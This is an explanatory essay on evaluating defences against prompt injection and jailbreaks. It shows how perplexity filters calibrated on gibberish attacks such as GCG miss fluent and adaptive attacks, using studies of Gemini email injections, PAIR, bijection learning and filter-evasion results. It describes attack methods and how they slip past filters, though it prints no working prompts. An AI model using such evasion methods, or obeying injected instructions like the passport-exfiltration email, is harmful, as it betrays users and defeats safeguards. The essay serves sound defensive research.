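# Why defences calibrated on crude attacks give false confidence

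## Attacks, filters and what a test of a defence measures

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The systems include spam filters, image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. A defence may be a filter that blocks suspicious inputs, or extra training that makes the system harder to mislead. Its developers need attacks to tune and test it, and they often use the ones at hand, such as gibberish produced by a search algorithm, templates copied from web forums, or spam with misspelt words. These attacks are easy to recognise, so a defence can score well against them and still give no protection against a hostile input that reads like an ordinary one.

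A clear example comes from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), which describes tests on early versions of Gemini 1.5, a language model used here as an email assistant. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which an attacker wrote. The email tells the model to send the attacker the user's passport number, which appears earlier in the conversation. One method of attack starts from a blunt version of this instruction and appends random fragments of text, keeping those that make the model more likely to comply, so the finished email ends in unrelated words and pieces of words. Another method produces an email in readable prose by having one language model draft the instruction and a second suggest improvements, round after round, until the target obeys.

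The team then added a filter that measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a language model. They set it to flag 1% of harmless emails.

| Model | Attack | Success with no defence | Caught by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gibberish | 84.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Fluent | 97.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gibberish | 99.4% | 68.75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Fluent | 98.2% | 0% |

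The detection figures are probably based on small counts (68.75% is exactly 11 in 16), but the gap between roughly 70% and zero does not depend on their exact values.

The email case is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that a model reads divert it from its user's task. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose wishes the attack goes against, the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. The distinction matters for testing because an injected instruction may ask for nothing objectionable in itself, only for a normal task such as sending an email. As Shi and colleagues point out, a model that never produced a harmful sentence could still follow such an instruction.

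### How a filter decides

A filter scores each input and blocks those on the wrong side of a threshold. A perplexity filter scores how strange the text is. A guard model, a separate classifier that labels a language model's inputs or outputs safe or unsafe, may use an estimated probability of harm as its score. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless inputs. In one configuration, the DeepMind filter caught 81% of the gibberish attacks with no false alarms, and 90.5% when the team allowed false alarms on 0.5% of harmless emails.

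The detection rate is the share of attacks that a filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate. Shi and colleagues also tried a guard model against the fluent emails. On Flash it caught 63.6% of them, but it also flagged 82.1% of the harmless emails. The team's explanation is that the harmless emails were spam and the guard model had been trained to spot objectionable content. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, asked researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole curve showing how the two rates change with the threshold.

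Moving the threshold helps only if attacks and harmless inputs score differently. If fluent attacks and ordinary emails have the same distribution of scores, any threshold that catches 30% of the attacks also blocks 30% of the ordinary emails, and the filter does no better than blocking 30% of all messages at random.

A third figure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack achieves its aim. It measures the model and filter together, so it can be low even when the filter does nothing. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources against six openly available models. A perplexity filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. With that filter in place, the attacks succeeded in 11.53% of conversations on average, against 13.33% with no defence. The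 filter flagged nothing, so it cannot have caused this small apparent improvement. Both rates were low because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a filter.

Success rates can also measure different things. The 98% in the email case is the success rate of the best of several attack emails, measured over 500 test conversations. The 13.33% is an average over a hundred prompts and six models, so comparing the two figures would not show which attack is stronger.

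### What a defence is calibrated on

Calibration here means choosing a defence's threshold, training data or settings by its results on a sample of attacks and harmless inputs. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an early study of perplexity filters, shows how much a defence's score can depend on that sample. It set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore let all of those requests through, and it caught every gibberish prompt that the attack algorithm had produced from them. This perfect score measured only how well perplexity separated those two collections.

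The DeepMind team set its threshold on harmless emails alone, but crude attacks still influenced the filter's design. The filter computes perplexity over a sliding window of text, and the team picked the window length that gave the best trade-off on its data, where gibberish was the only attack the filter could catch. Gibberish also led to the choice of perplexity as the measure, because it makes perplexity look like a sign of attack.

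A crude attack is a hostile input with a surface mark that a given defence can recognise. A natural-looking attack is one whose measurable surface features fall within the range of ordinary input. Which description fits an attack depends on the defence. A jailbreak template copied from a forum is fluent English and passes a perplexity filter, but a filter with a list of known templates would stop it. Detection of the fluent emails also depended on the defence. When Shi and colleagues replaced the perplexity filter with a prompt asking the model itself whether its input contained an injection, Pro identified all of them, with false alarms on 2% of harmless emails. Flash identified 65.1% of them, and 96% of those that would otherwise have worked.

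Crude does not mean weak, either. Against undefended Pro the gibberish emails did slightly better than the fluent ones.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks prepared without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or searches for to beat the particular defence under test. Whether an attack is adaptive is separate from how natural it looks. The prompts that Pratap and colleagues collected beat a perplexity filter, even though they were already in circulation and nobody had shaped them to do so.

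A defence that stops ready-made attacks can fail against attacks adapted to it. Prompt sandwiching, a defence against prompt injection, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on the user's task. Nasr and colleagues first tested it with the ready-made attacks of AgentDojo, a public test for software agents, and saw success rates as low as 1%. They then used a search program that proposed injections, observed how the defended system responded, and improved the promising ones, which raised the success rate above 95%. One successful type of injection presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's own task required, so a reminder of the user's task is no help against it.

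If attacks written without knowledge of a defence get past it, better-informed ones will too, so failing a static test is strong evidence against a defence. Passing one shows much less. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", because researchers tuned the existing attacks against earlier defences and the same settings may not suit a new one. Even a thorough adaptive test cannot prove a defence secure; it can only show that a determined effort to break it failed.

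### What the attacker knows

How an attacker can adapt depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and can spend. In image recognition it usually includes a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the test allows. For knowledge, Carlini and Wagner used three levels, which they took from earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector is present and attacks the bare classifier.
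- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector itself, with all its parameters.

Carlini and Wagner's results for one detector show that its high detection rate depended on the attacker not knowing about it. The defence retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra category for manipulated images. It flagged 98.5% of new manipulated images when the attacker was unaware of the defence. When the attacker had the retrained network, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image had to grow by only about 10%. For the intermediate level of knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one network on each half, and developed the attack on the first network before trying it on the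 second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than the same procedure needed against an undefended classifier.

Carlini and Wagner included an attacker unaware of the detector only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the pair regretted not saying so explicitly, and asked researchers not to cite the work to justify testing against such an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires any credible threat model to assume, at minimum, that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send the model queries.

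This standard comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published *La Cryptographie militaire* in 1883. One of his six requirements for a military cipher was that the system should not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By "the system" he meant the codebooks, tables and devices, as distinct from the key, which the correspondents can change. His reason was that an army has to give this equipment to many people and may lose it in any engagement. He was also astonished that professors recommended ciphers for use in war that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and he blamed this misplaced confidence partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking. Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must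 lie only in the choice of keys and everything else counts as public.

The principle still allows a defender some secrets in machine learning. Carlini and colleagues require that a secret be easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both requirements. A fixed threshold is a poor choice of secret, because an attacker who can send messages and see which ones get through can estimate it.

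Many real attackers know nothing about the filter they face and paste in whatever they found online. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors have practical value against such people. But a single informed attacker can find an input that works, and the uninformed can then copy it.

### Average accuracy and worst-case security

In ordinary machine learning, testers can use a random sample of a few hundred inputs to estimate tolerably well how often a system will err in use. For security, they need to know how badly the system does on the input an opponent would choose. Shi and colleagues use the example of a battery. Someone could know how often it fails dramatically in normal use without knowing how easily an attacker could make it fail from a distance.

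Let *s(a)* be the success rate of attack *a* against some defence, and let *A* be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. A static test takes attacks *a*₁ to *a*ₙ from *A* and usually reports their average success rate, (*s(a*₁*)* + … + *s(a*ₙ*)*)/*n*. But security depends on the maximum of *s(a)* over all of *A*. The highest success rate in the sample is a lower bound on that maximum. However large the sample is, it gives no upper bound unless there is some further reason to think that the untested attacks are no stronger than the tested ones.

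Random testing is a poor way to find a system's worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing even one failure. That failure rate is negligible for a harmless user, but an attacker who finds a failing input by search can reuse it. The DeepMind tests assume this kind of reuse, with one email working on many users whose conversations the attacker has never seen.

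The filter's results on gibberish would have carried over to the fluent emails if those emails had also been improbable text. They would carry over to an adaptive attacker if no attacker could make an injection probable without stopping it from working. Both conditions concern attacks outside the test, so they need separate evidence. Any such defence needs this kind of evidence before its success against one set of attacks can support a claim about others.

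## How the mix of attacks in a test sets the reported score

Most test sets pool several attack families, which are groups of attacks that work in the same way and leave similar marks. The overall detection rate is then an average over the families, weighted by how many attacks of each the testers included. If family *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the test, and the filter catches a fraction *d*ᵢ of that family, the overall rate is

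*D* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where the shares add up to 1. The *d*ᵢ depend on the filter and its threshold. The *w*ᵢ depend only on what the testers collected.

Take an invented test of 1,000 attacks. The last column gives each family's share of the attacks that the filter will meet in use.

| Family | Attacks in the test | Caught | Detection rate | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
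| Gibberish | 900 | 891 | 99% | 20% |
| Known templates | 80 | 56 | 70% | 30% |
| Fluent | 20 | 3 | 15% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 100% |

The developer reports that the filter catches 95% of attacks. In use, the same filter at the same threshold catches 0.2 × 99% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.5 × 15% = 48.3%. The testers could have reported any figure from 15% to 99% by changing only the mix. Moving one percentage point of the test from gibberish to fluent attacks lowers the score by 0.84 percentage points. A developer who publishes the rate for each family at least lets readers calculate the score for their own mix of attacks.

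The mix also affects calibration, because developers often choose between versions of a filter by overall score. Suppose a second version catches all 900 gibberish attacks, the same 56 templates and none of the fluent attacks. Its score of 95.6% makes it look like an improvement, but in use it would catch only 41% of attacks.

### An attacker who can choose

The 48.3% would be a fair forecast for a group of senders who never change their methods, but an attacker who can choose a method has no reason to follow the group's mix of methods.

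Let *q*ᵢ be the success rate of family *i* against the model with no filter. If the filter is equally likely to catch attacks that work and attacks that do not, the family's success rate against the model and filter together is *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ). The attacker wants the family with the largest product, which is the one with the smallest detection rate *d*ᵢ when all families work equally well on the model. In the example, that is the fluent family, 85% of which gets past the filter. If the model refused every fluent attack, the attacker would switch to templates, and the relevant detection rate would be 70%. So the relevant figure is the smallest detection rate among attacks that work on the model, not the 95% average.

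The assumption in that calculation can fail. When Gemini 1.5 Flash checked its own input, it caught the fluent emails that would have worked much more often than the rest. Testers can avoid the problem by first running each attack on the undefended model and measuring detection only on the ones that succeed.

An attacker can find the best method by trying several. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much this helps on small openly available models with no filter. One of their attacks, PAIR, has a language model rewrite a harmful request over several rounds, using the target's replies. They ran it with three styles of persuasion and one, two or three rounds, on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Against the model Mistral-7B, the nine settings succeeded on 39.7% of requests on average, and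 the best setting succeeded on 69%. With three rounds, at least one of the three styles succeeded on 88% of requests, because different styles worked on different requests.

The gap was wider for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate over 36 settings was 2.7% and the best setting reached 17%, but at least one setting succeeded on 43 of the 100 requests. Some of that increase must come from trying each request 36 times. The attacker benefits either way, but an average over settings, which is the formula for *D* with equal shares, does not show that benefit.

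### What a confidence interval covers

Developers sometimes attach a confidence interval to a detection rate. A standard choice is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials it runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The 950 catches in 1,000 give an interval from about 93.5% to 96.2%. The 3 catches in 20 fluent attacks give one from about 5% to 36%. The test therefore pins down the average tightly and says very little about the family that an attacker would choose. To know the fluent rate to within about five points either way, the testers would need some 200 fluent attacks.

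The narrow interval excludes the 48.3% that the filter achieves in use because it estimates only how far the result might move by chance if the testers drew another 1,000 attacks from the same source. Testing 10,000 attacks in the original proportions would shrink the interval to roughly 94.6% to 95.4%, but would not give a better estimate of the filter's score on a different mix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems as reliability, which concerns sampling variation, and validity, which concerns whether the number measures what people take it to measure. The paper treats a success rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by a threat model, which includes the distribution of requests an attacker might make. Changing that distribution changes the quantity, so an interval for the old quantity does not apply to the new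 one.

It is generous to assume that the attacks are random draws. If the 80 template attacks come from four templates with twenty requests pasted into each, a filter that recognises a template will probably catch all twenty attacks that use it. The test then has closer to four independent cases than 80.

### Scores that cover every threshold

A detection rate depends on the threshold, so researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A filter that scores inputs at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC still depends on the mix of attacks in the test.

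Suppose a filter gives harmless inputs scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. The filter catches 99.6% of crude attacks, which score N(5,1), but only 3.4% of natural-looking attacks, which score N(0.5,1). If 90% of the attacks in the test are crude, the pooled detection rate is 90%.

The AUC looks even better. It is 0.9998 for the crude attacks alone and 0.64 for the natural-looking ones alone. Because the AUC is a probability over randomly chosen attacks, the pooled value is again a weighted average, 0.9 × 0.9998 + 0.1 × 0.64, or about 0.96. To catch half of the natural-looking attacks, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 0.5, where the filter also flags 31% of harmless inputs. Most readers would not expect this, because they would take an AUC of 0.96 to mean a strong filter with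 room to adjust the threshold.

Real benchmarks show a similar averaging. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 data sets of attacks and harmless prompts and trained a classifier on the internal activity of a language model as it read them. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same data sets, but the pooled AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each data set from training in turn. That drop of about eight points is an average. On six data sets with official test portions, accuracy fell by between 1 and 25 points. Fomin notes that the classifier scores near the ceiling under both methods on easy collections of harmless prompts, so these collections contribute almost nothing to the gap and pull the average towards zero.

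### Repeated attempts

A rate per attempt also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If each attempt independently gets through with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A filter that detects 95% of attacks may therefore barely hinder someone who can send messages for free, since fifty such attempts would give them about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one through.

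Real attempts are not independent, so the 92% can be too high or too low. A filter with no random element always returns the same result for the same message, so resending it achieves nothing. Some requests are also much harder to get through than others. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on half of an attacker's requests and never on the other half. The average is still 5% per attempt, but after fifty attempts on each request, the attacker has succeeded on about 50% of the requests instead of 92%.

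Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the effect of this unevenness over long runs, using repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. On most models, the average success rate across all requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests had tiny success rates per attempt and kept failing for a very long time. The exception was Llama 3 8B, on which every request eventually worked and the average rose faster. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the slow rise as a power law in the number of attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the law is a clean one.

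Prompt injection tests by the security firm Gray Swan show the same shortfall. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
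|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 results come from an earlier benchmark than the other two, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1, a later model than Opus 5, is its most robust on the newer benchmark.

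The system card also shows that attacks can succeed at nearly the same rate per attempt in two settings but affect very different shares of the scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding tasks and 0.54% in tasks where the model operates a computer's screen. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes, about 15 in total, all occurred in one of 14. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another model's developer, also reports success both per attempt and per scenario. In several areas, including cyberattacks and prompt injection, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

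Attackers who learn from each failure can succeed more often than attackers whose attempts are independent. In the PAIR experiment on Mistral-7B, the most effective style succeeded on 24% of requests with one round and 69% with three. Three independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of success, would succeed on 56% of requests.

A comparison between attacks or defences has to give each the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first counted a request as broken if the best of 392 sampled responses succeeded, while the second had only one response per request. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

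Repeating a request can raise the reported success rate as an attack would. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023. With one response per request, a language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted none as successful. With 100 responses to each unchanged request, it counted half of the requests as broken. A cruder judge, which looked only for missing refusal phrases, counted all of them, although some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. More responses give the model more chances to fail and the judge more chances to be wrong.

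### Why test sets fill up with crude attacks

The 900 gibberish attacks in the worked example are an exaggeration, but there are practical reasons for a test set to be weighted towards crude attacks. Published attacks are easy to copy, and Nasr and colleagues list several defence evaluations that reuse fixed collections of known jailbreaks or injections. A tester can also paste 500 requests into one template to get 500 test cases.

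A program can generate gibberish attacks without a human writer, though this takes computing time. The best-known search algorithm, GCG, can run for 500 rounds of 512 queries each to produce one suffix of 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. It runs unattended, and anyone can reuse the result. Effective fluent attacks have usually required skilled people, and Nasr and colleagues collected theirs through a competition with more than 500 participants. Language models can now write such attacks too, but they still have to try many drafts against a target.

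Another reason is that crude attacks are easier to label. A prompt copied from a collection of attacks is already marked as hostile, and a string of random fragments leaves little doubt. Whether a fluent injection counts as an attack may depend on what the user wanted. Nasr and colleagues describe one that presented deleting a file as a routine company procedure. Out of context it reads like an ordinary workplace note, so a tester has to know what the user asked for to see that it is an attack. Even direct requests can be hard to label. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that a published test had classed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly permissible.

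Public attacks also go out of date. Nasr and colleagues point out that the prompts in these collections worked on some earlier model when published, but may not work now. Developers may since have trained their models to refuse those prompts. Anthropic retired one public injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes scores clustering near the maximum on widely used safety tests too, where most responses do little to rank the models.

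Outdated attacks inflate a filter's score. If the model would refuse all 900 gibberish prompts without the filter, catching them adds no protection, but the 891 that the filter catches still count as successes. Only the other 100 attacks can do harm, and the filter catches 59 of those. If the testers removed the attacks that no longer work, the reported score would fall from 95% to 59%.

A sample of only live attacks is not neutral either. Anthropic's replacement benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, picked because they transferred well from one model to another. Anthropic warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with the rest, because participants had targeted that model when developing the attacks.

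### Separating the causes behind one rate

An overall rate averages out other differences besides attack family. Examiners handle a similar problem with item response theory, which estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied this method to jailbreaks in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They gave 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations (models from five companies under various settings) and collected ten responses to each prompt from each configuration, about 1.9 million in all.

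In the simplest version, a model with robustness *θ* responds safely to a prompt of hardness *β* with probability σ(*θ* − *β*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The study's version for model *j*, prompt *i* and language *L* is

P(safe) = σ(*α*ᵢ[(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼL) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*L + *τ*ᵢL)])

Its terms stand for the possible causes of a failure:

- *θ*ⱼ is the model's general robustness, and *δ*ⱼL the amount by which it is stronger or weaker in language *L* than in English.
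- *β*ᵢ is the hardness of the prompt in English, and *γ*L the extra difficulty of the language as a whole.
- *τ*ᵢL is any remaining difficulty of that prompt in that language.
- *α*ᵢ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Overall jailbreak rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, and similar rates could have different causes. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok, which averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which fits earlier work that had led researchers to expect more failures in languages with little training data. Adding English prompts to a mixed-language test would therefore tend to make Grok look worse and those GPT models look better, even if none of the models had changed.

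Some failures came from the test itself. Among the prompts with the largest unexplained gaps between languages, the team found six severe mistranslations. One turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a request about warming it. A separate check rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless. A model that answers such a prompt may add to the jailbreak rate without doing anything unsafe.

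The study gives less reason to avoid averaging over kinds of harm. Models that refused one kind generally refused the others, and a single underlying factor explained most of the pattern. The evidence for this was strong on the main data set but only just met the team's criterion on a second one. The study varied languages and prompts but not attack techniques, so it does not show that models robust to gibberish attacks also tend to be robust to fluent ones.

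Zhang and colleagues then tested whether separating the causes helped predict new results. When they left a language out of the fitting, their model separated safe from unsafe responses in that language with an AUC of 0.875, while predictions from past failure rates by language did no better than chance. When they left out a family of models, a simple table of past failure rates for each prompt and language did better than their model, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.834.

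## Filters that flag improbable text

Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search algorithm behind many gibberish attacks, in 2023. It adds a suffix to a request that a language model would refuse, then alters the suffix, keeping changes that make the model more likely to start its reply by agreeing. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the suffix tends to become a jumble of word fragments, symbols and scraps of code. Suffixes developed on freely available models also worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT.

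People rarely type anything like these suffixes, so researchers soon tried filtering out improbable text.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. For a text *x* of *t* tokens,

PPL(*x*) = exp[−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)]

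where *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token *i* given the tokens before it. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/5, 1/10 and 1/4. Their product is 1/400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, or about 4.5. This is the perplexity the text would have if the model had faced 4.5 equally likely options at every step. If the last token had a probability of 1/10,000 instead, the perplexity would be 31.6.

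One odd token can therefore greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd", which leaves the meaning unchanged, raises it to 1,045.

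A whole-prompt filter computes one perplexity for the entire input, so a long fluent passage can hide a short strange one. If an 80-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt scores only 20^0.8 × 10,000^0.2, or about 69. A windowed filter scores short stretches of text separately and uses the highest score. A ten-token window inside that suffix would score around 10,000.

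*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a threshold of 1,000 means little unless the developer also names the model used for scoring.

### Early results against GCG

In 2023 Neel Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five small open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. With thresholds set on AdvBench's plain requests, the windowed filter caught every GCG prompt, and the whole-prompt filter missed only 1% on one of the models.

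The filters did worse on harmless text. Jain and colleagues ran them on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection for testing chatbots. Averaged across the five scoring models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of the instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. With one of the models, the windowed filter flagged 16%. The team rounded the 8.9% average to one in ten, considered it untenable to drop that many harmless queries, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

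Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, so a perplexity threshold alone risked many false alarms. Many of these ordinary prompts were very short, whereas GCG prompts are fairly long because they contain a complete request and a suffix, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On the test data, it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

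The pooled detection rate is still 93%, because only 6% of the attacks in the test were human-written. Alon and Kamfonas reported results for the two groups separately and said that the classifier could not detect human-written jailbreaks. They also warned that perplexity would not help against attacks that scored like human writing.

### The argument that fluent attacks are weak

Jain and colleagues had some evidence that automated search would struggle to find attacks that were both fluent and effective. They gave GCG a mixed objective, with a weight *α* on low perplexity and 1 − *α* on getting the model to comply. At *α* = 0.1, almost all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At larger weights, prompts with the suffix succeeded less often than the harmful request alone. The filter seemed to work even against an attacker who knew about it,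 because making the attack fluent also made it ineffective.

This was a surprise, since informed attackers had beaten most detectors in image recognition. The team reasoned that an image attack can adjust each pixel by tiny amounts, whereas a text attack has to swap whole tokens, which leaves much less room to meet two aims at once. The team also estimated that text attacks took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. The GCG runs took 513,000 model evaluations.

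GCG had trouble finding strong fluent attacks in the experiment, but that does not establish that such attacks are rare. One of the study's results suggested that the search was far from its limit. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10, at the same *α*, raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of prompts that passed the ten-token windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues left open whether the weakness of text search would change rapidly.

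### Fluent attacks since 2025

Search methods have improved. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared four existing search attacks on Llama-3-8B in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 42% to zero, and cut two others to zero from 25% and 15%. The fourth, COLD-Attack, includes a reward for fluent text and fell only from 35% to 26%. Their new attack, whose short suffixes read like ordinary phrases, still succeeded on 87% of requests.

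COLD-Attack was a little weaker than GCG on the unfiltered Llama-3, as the early argument would predict. But across the four models that Xiu and colleagues tested without a filter, it averaged 47% to GCG's 25.5%, so rewarding fluency had not made it a weak attack in general.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) reports a sharper contrast. Its representative fluent suffixes had a median perplexity of 23, against 29,885 for GCG's. Both attacks were tested on 13 models behind a filter with Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity threshold of 1,000. Each attack had eight suffixes per request, and a request counted as a success if any of them worked. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%, but the fluent suffixes' rate only from 76.9% to 76.0%.

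With only one suffix per request and no filter, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, at roughly 31%. The fluent suffixes did better over eight tries because different suffixes tended to fail on different requests. The equal result with one suffix is still strong evidence against the early argument, which implied that the fluent suffixes would be much weaker even on a single try. Finding eight fluent suffixes also took about a seventeenth of the computation that Li and Liu spent on a matching set from GCG.

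In the same comparison, suffixes made mostly of random characters succeeded on 54.4% of requests without the filter and 52.7% with it. The random text had a perplexity of 871, just under the threshold. A person would spot it at once, but Alon and Kamfonas had chosen the threshold on a sample in which nearly all the attacks came from GCG, which produces far more improbable gibberish.

Windowed filters are harder to get past because a prompt has to be fluent throughout. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) used a ten-token window that moves one token at a time, and set the threshold to flag 0.5% of harmless prompts. The table averages the success rates they reported for the four models on which they ran all of these attacks.

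| Attack | Kind of text | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gibberish suffix | 50.5% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Long, mostly fluent template | 39.9% | 0% |
| PAIR | Wordy rewrite by a language model | 46.7% | 15.4% |
| TAP | Wordy rewrite by a language model | 55.9% | 13.8% |
| LatentBreak | Original request with some words replaced | 48.7% | 44.8% |

AutoDAN's templates have low average perplexity but contain short improbable stretches, which a windowed perplexity filter detects. PAIR and TAP's rewrites also contain some. Word replacement keeps the prompt short and creates few such stretches, so the filter only slightly reduces its success rate.

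A windowed filter can therefore stop more than pure gibberish, though the benefit may not carry over to another setting. In the Gemini tests by Shi and colleagues, a windowed filter caught none of the emails that TAP produced. That filter differed from the one Mura and colleagues tested in its window length, its scoring model and the harmless samples used to set its threshold. The difference in samples may matter most. Mura and colleagues used prompts from public chat and instruction collections, while Shi and colleagues used spam emails, which probably contain more odd text and so raise the threshold.

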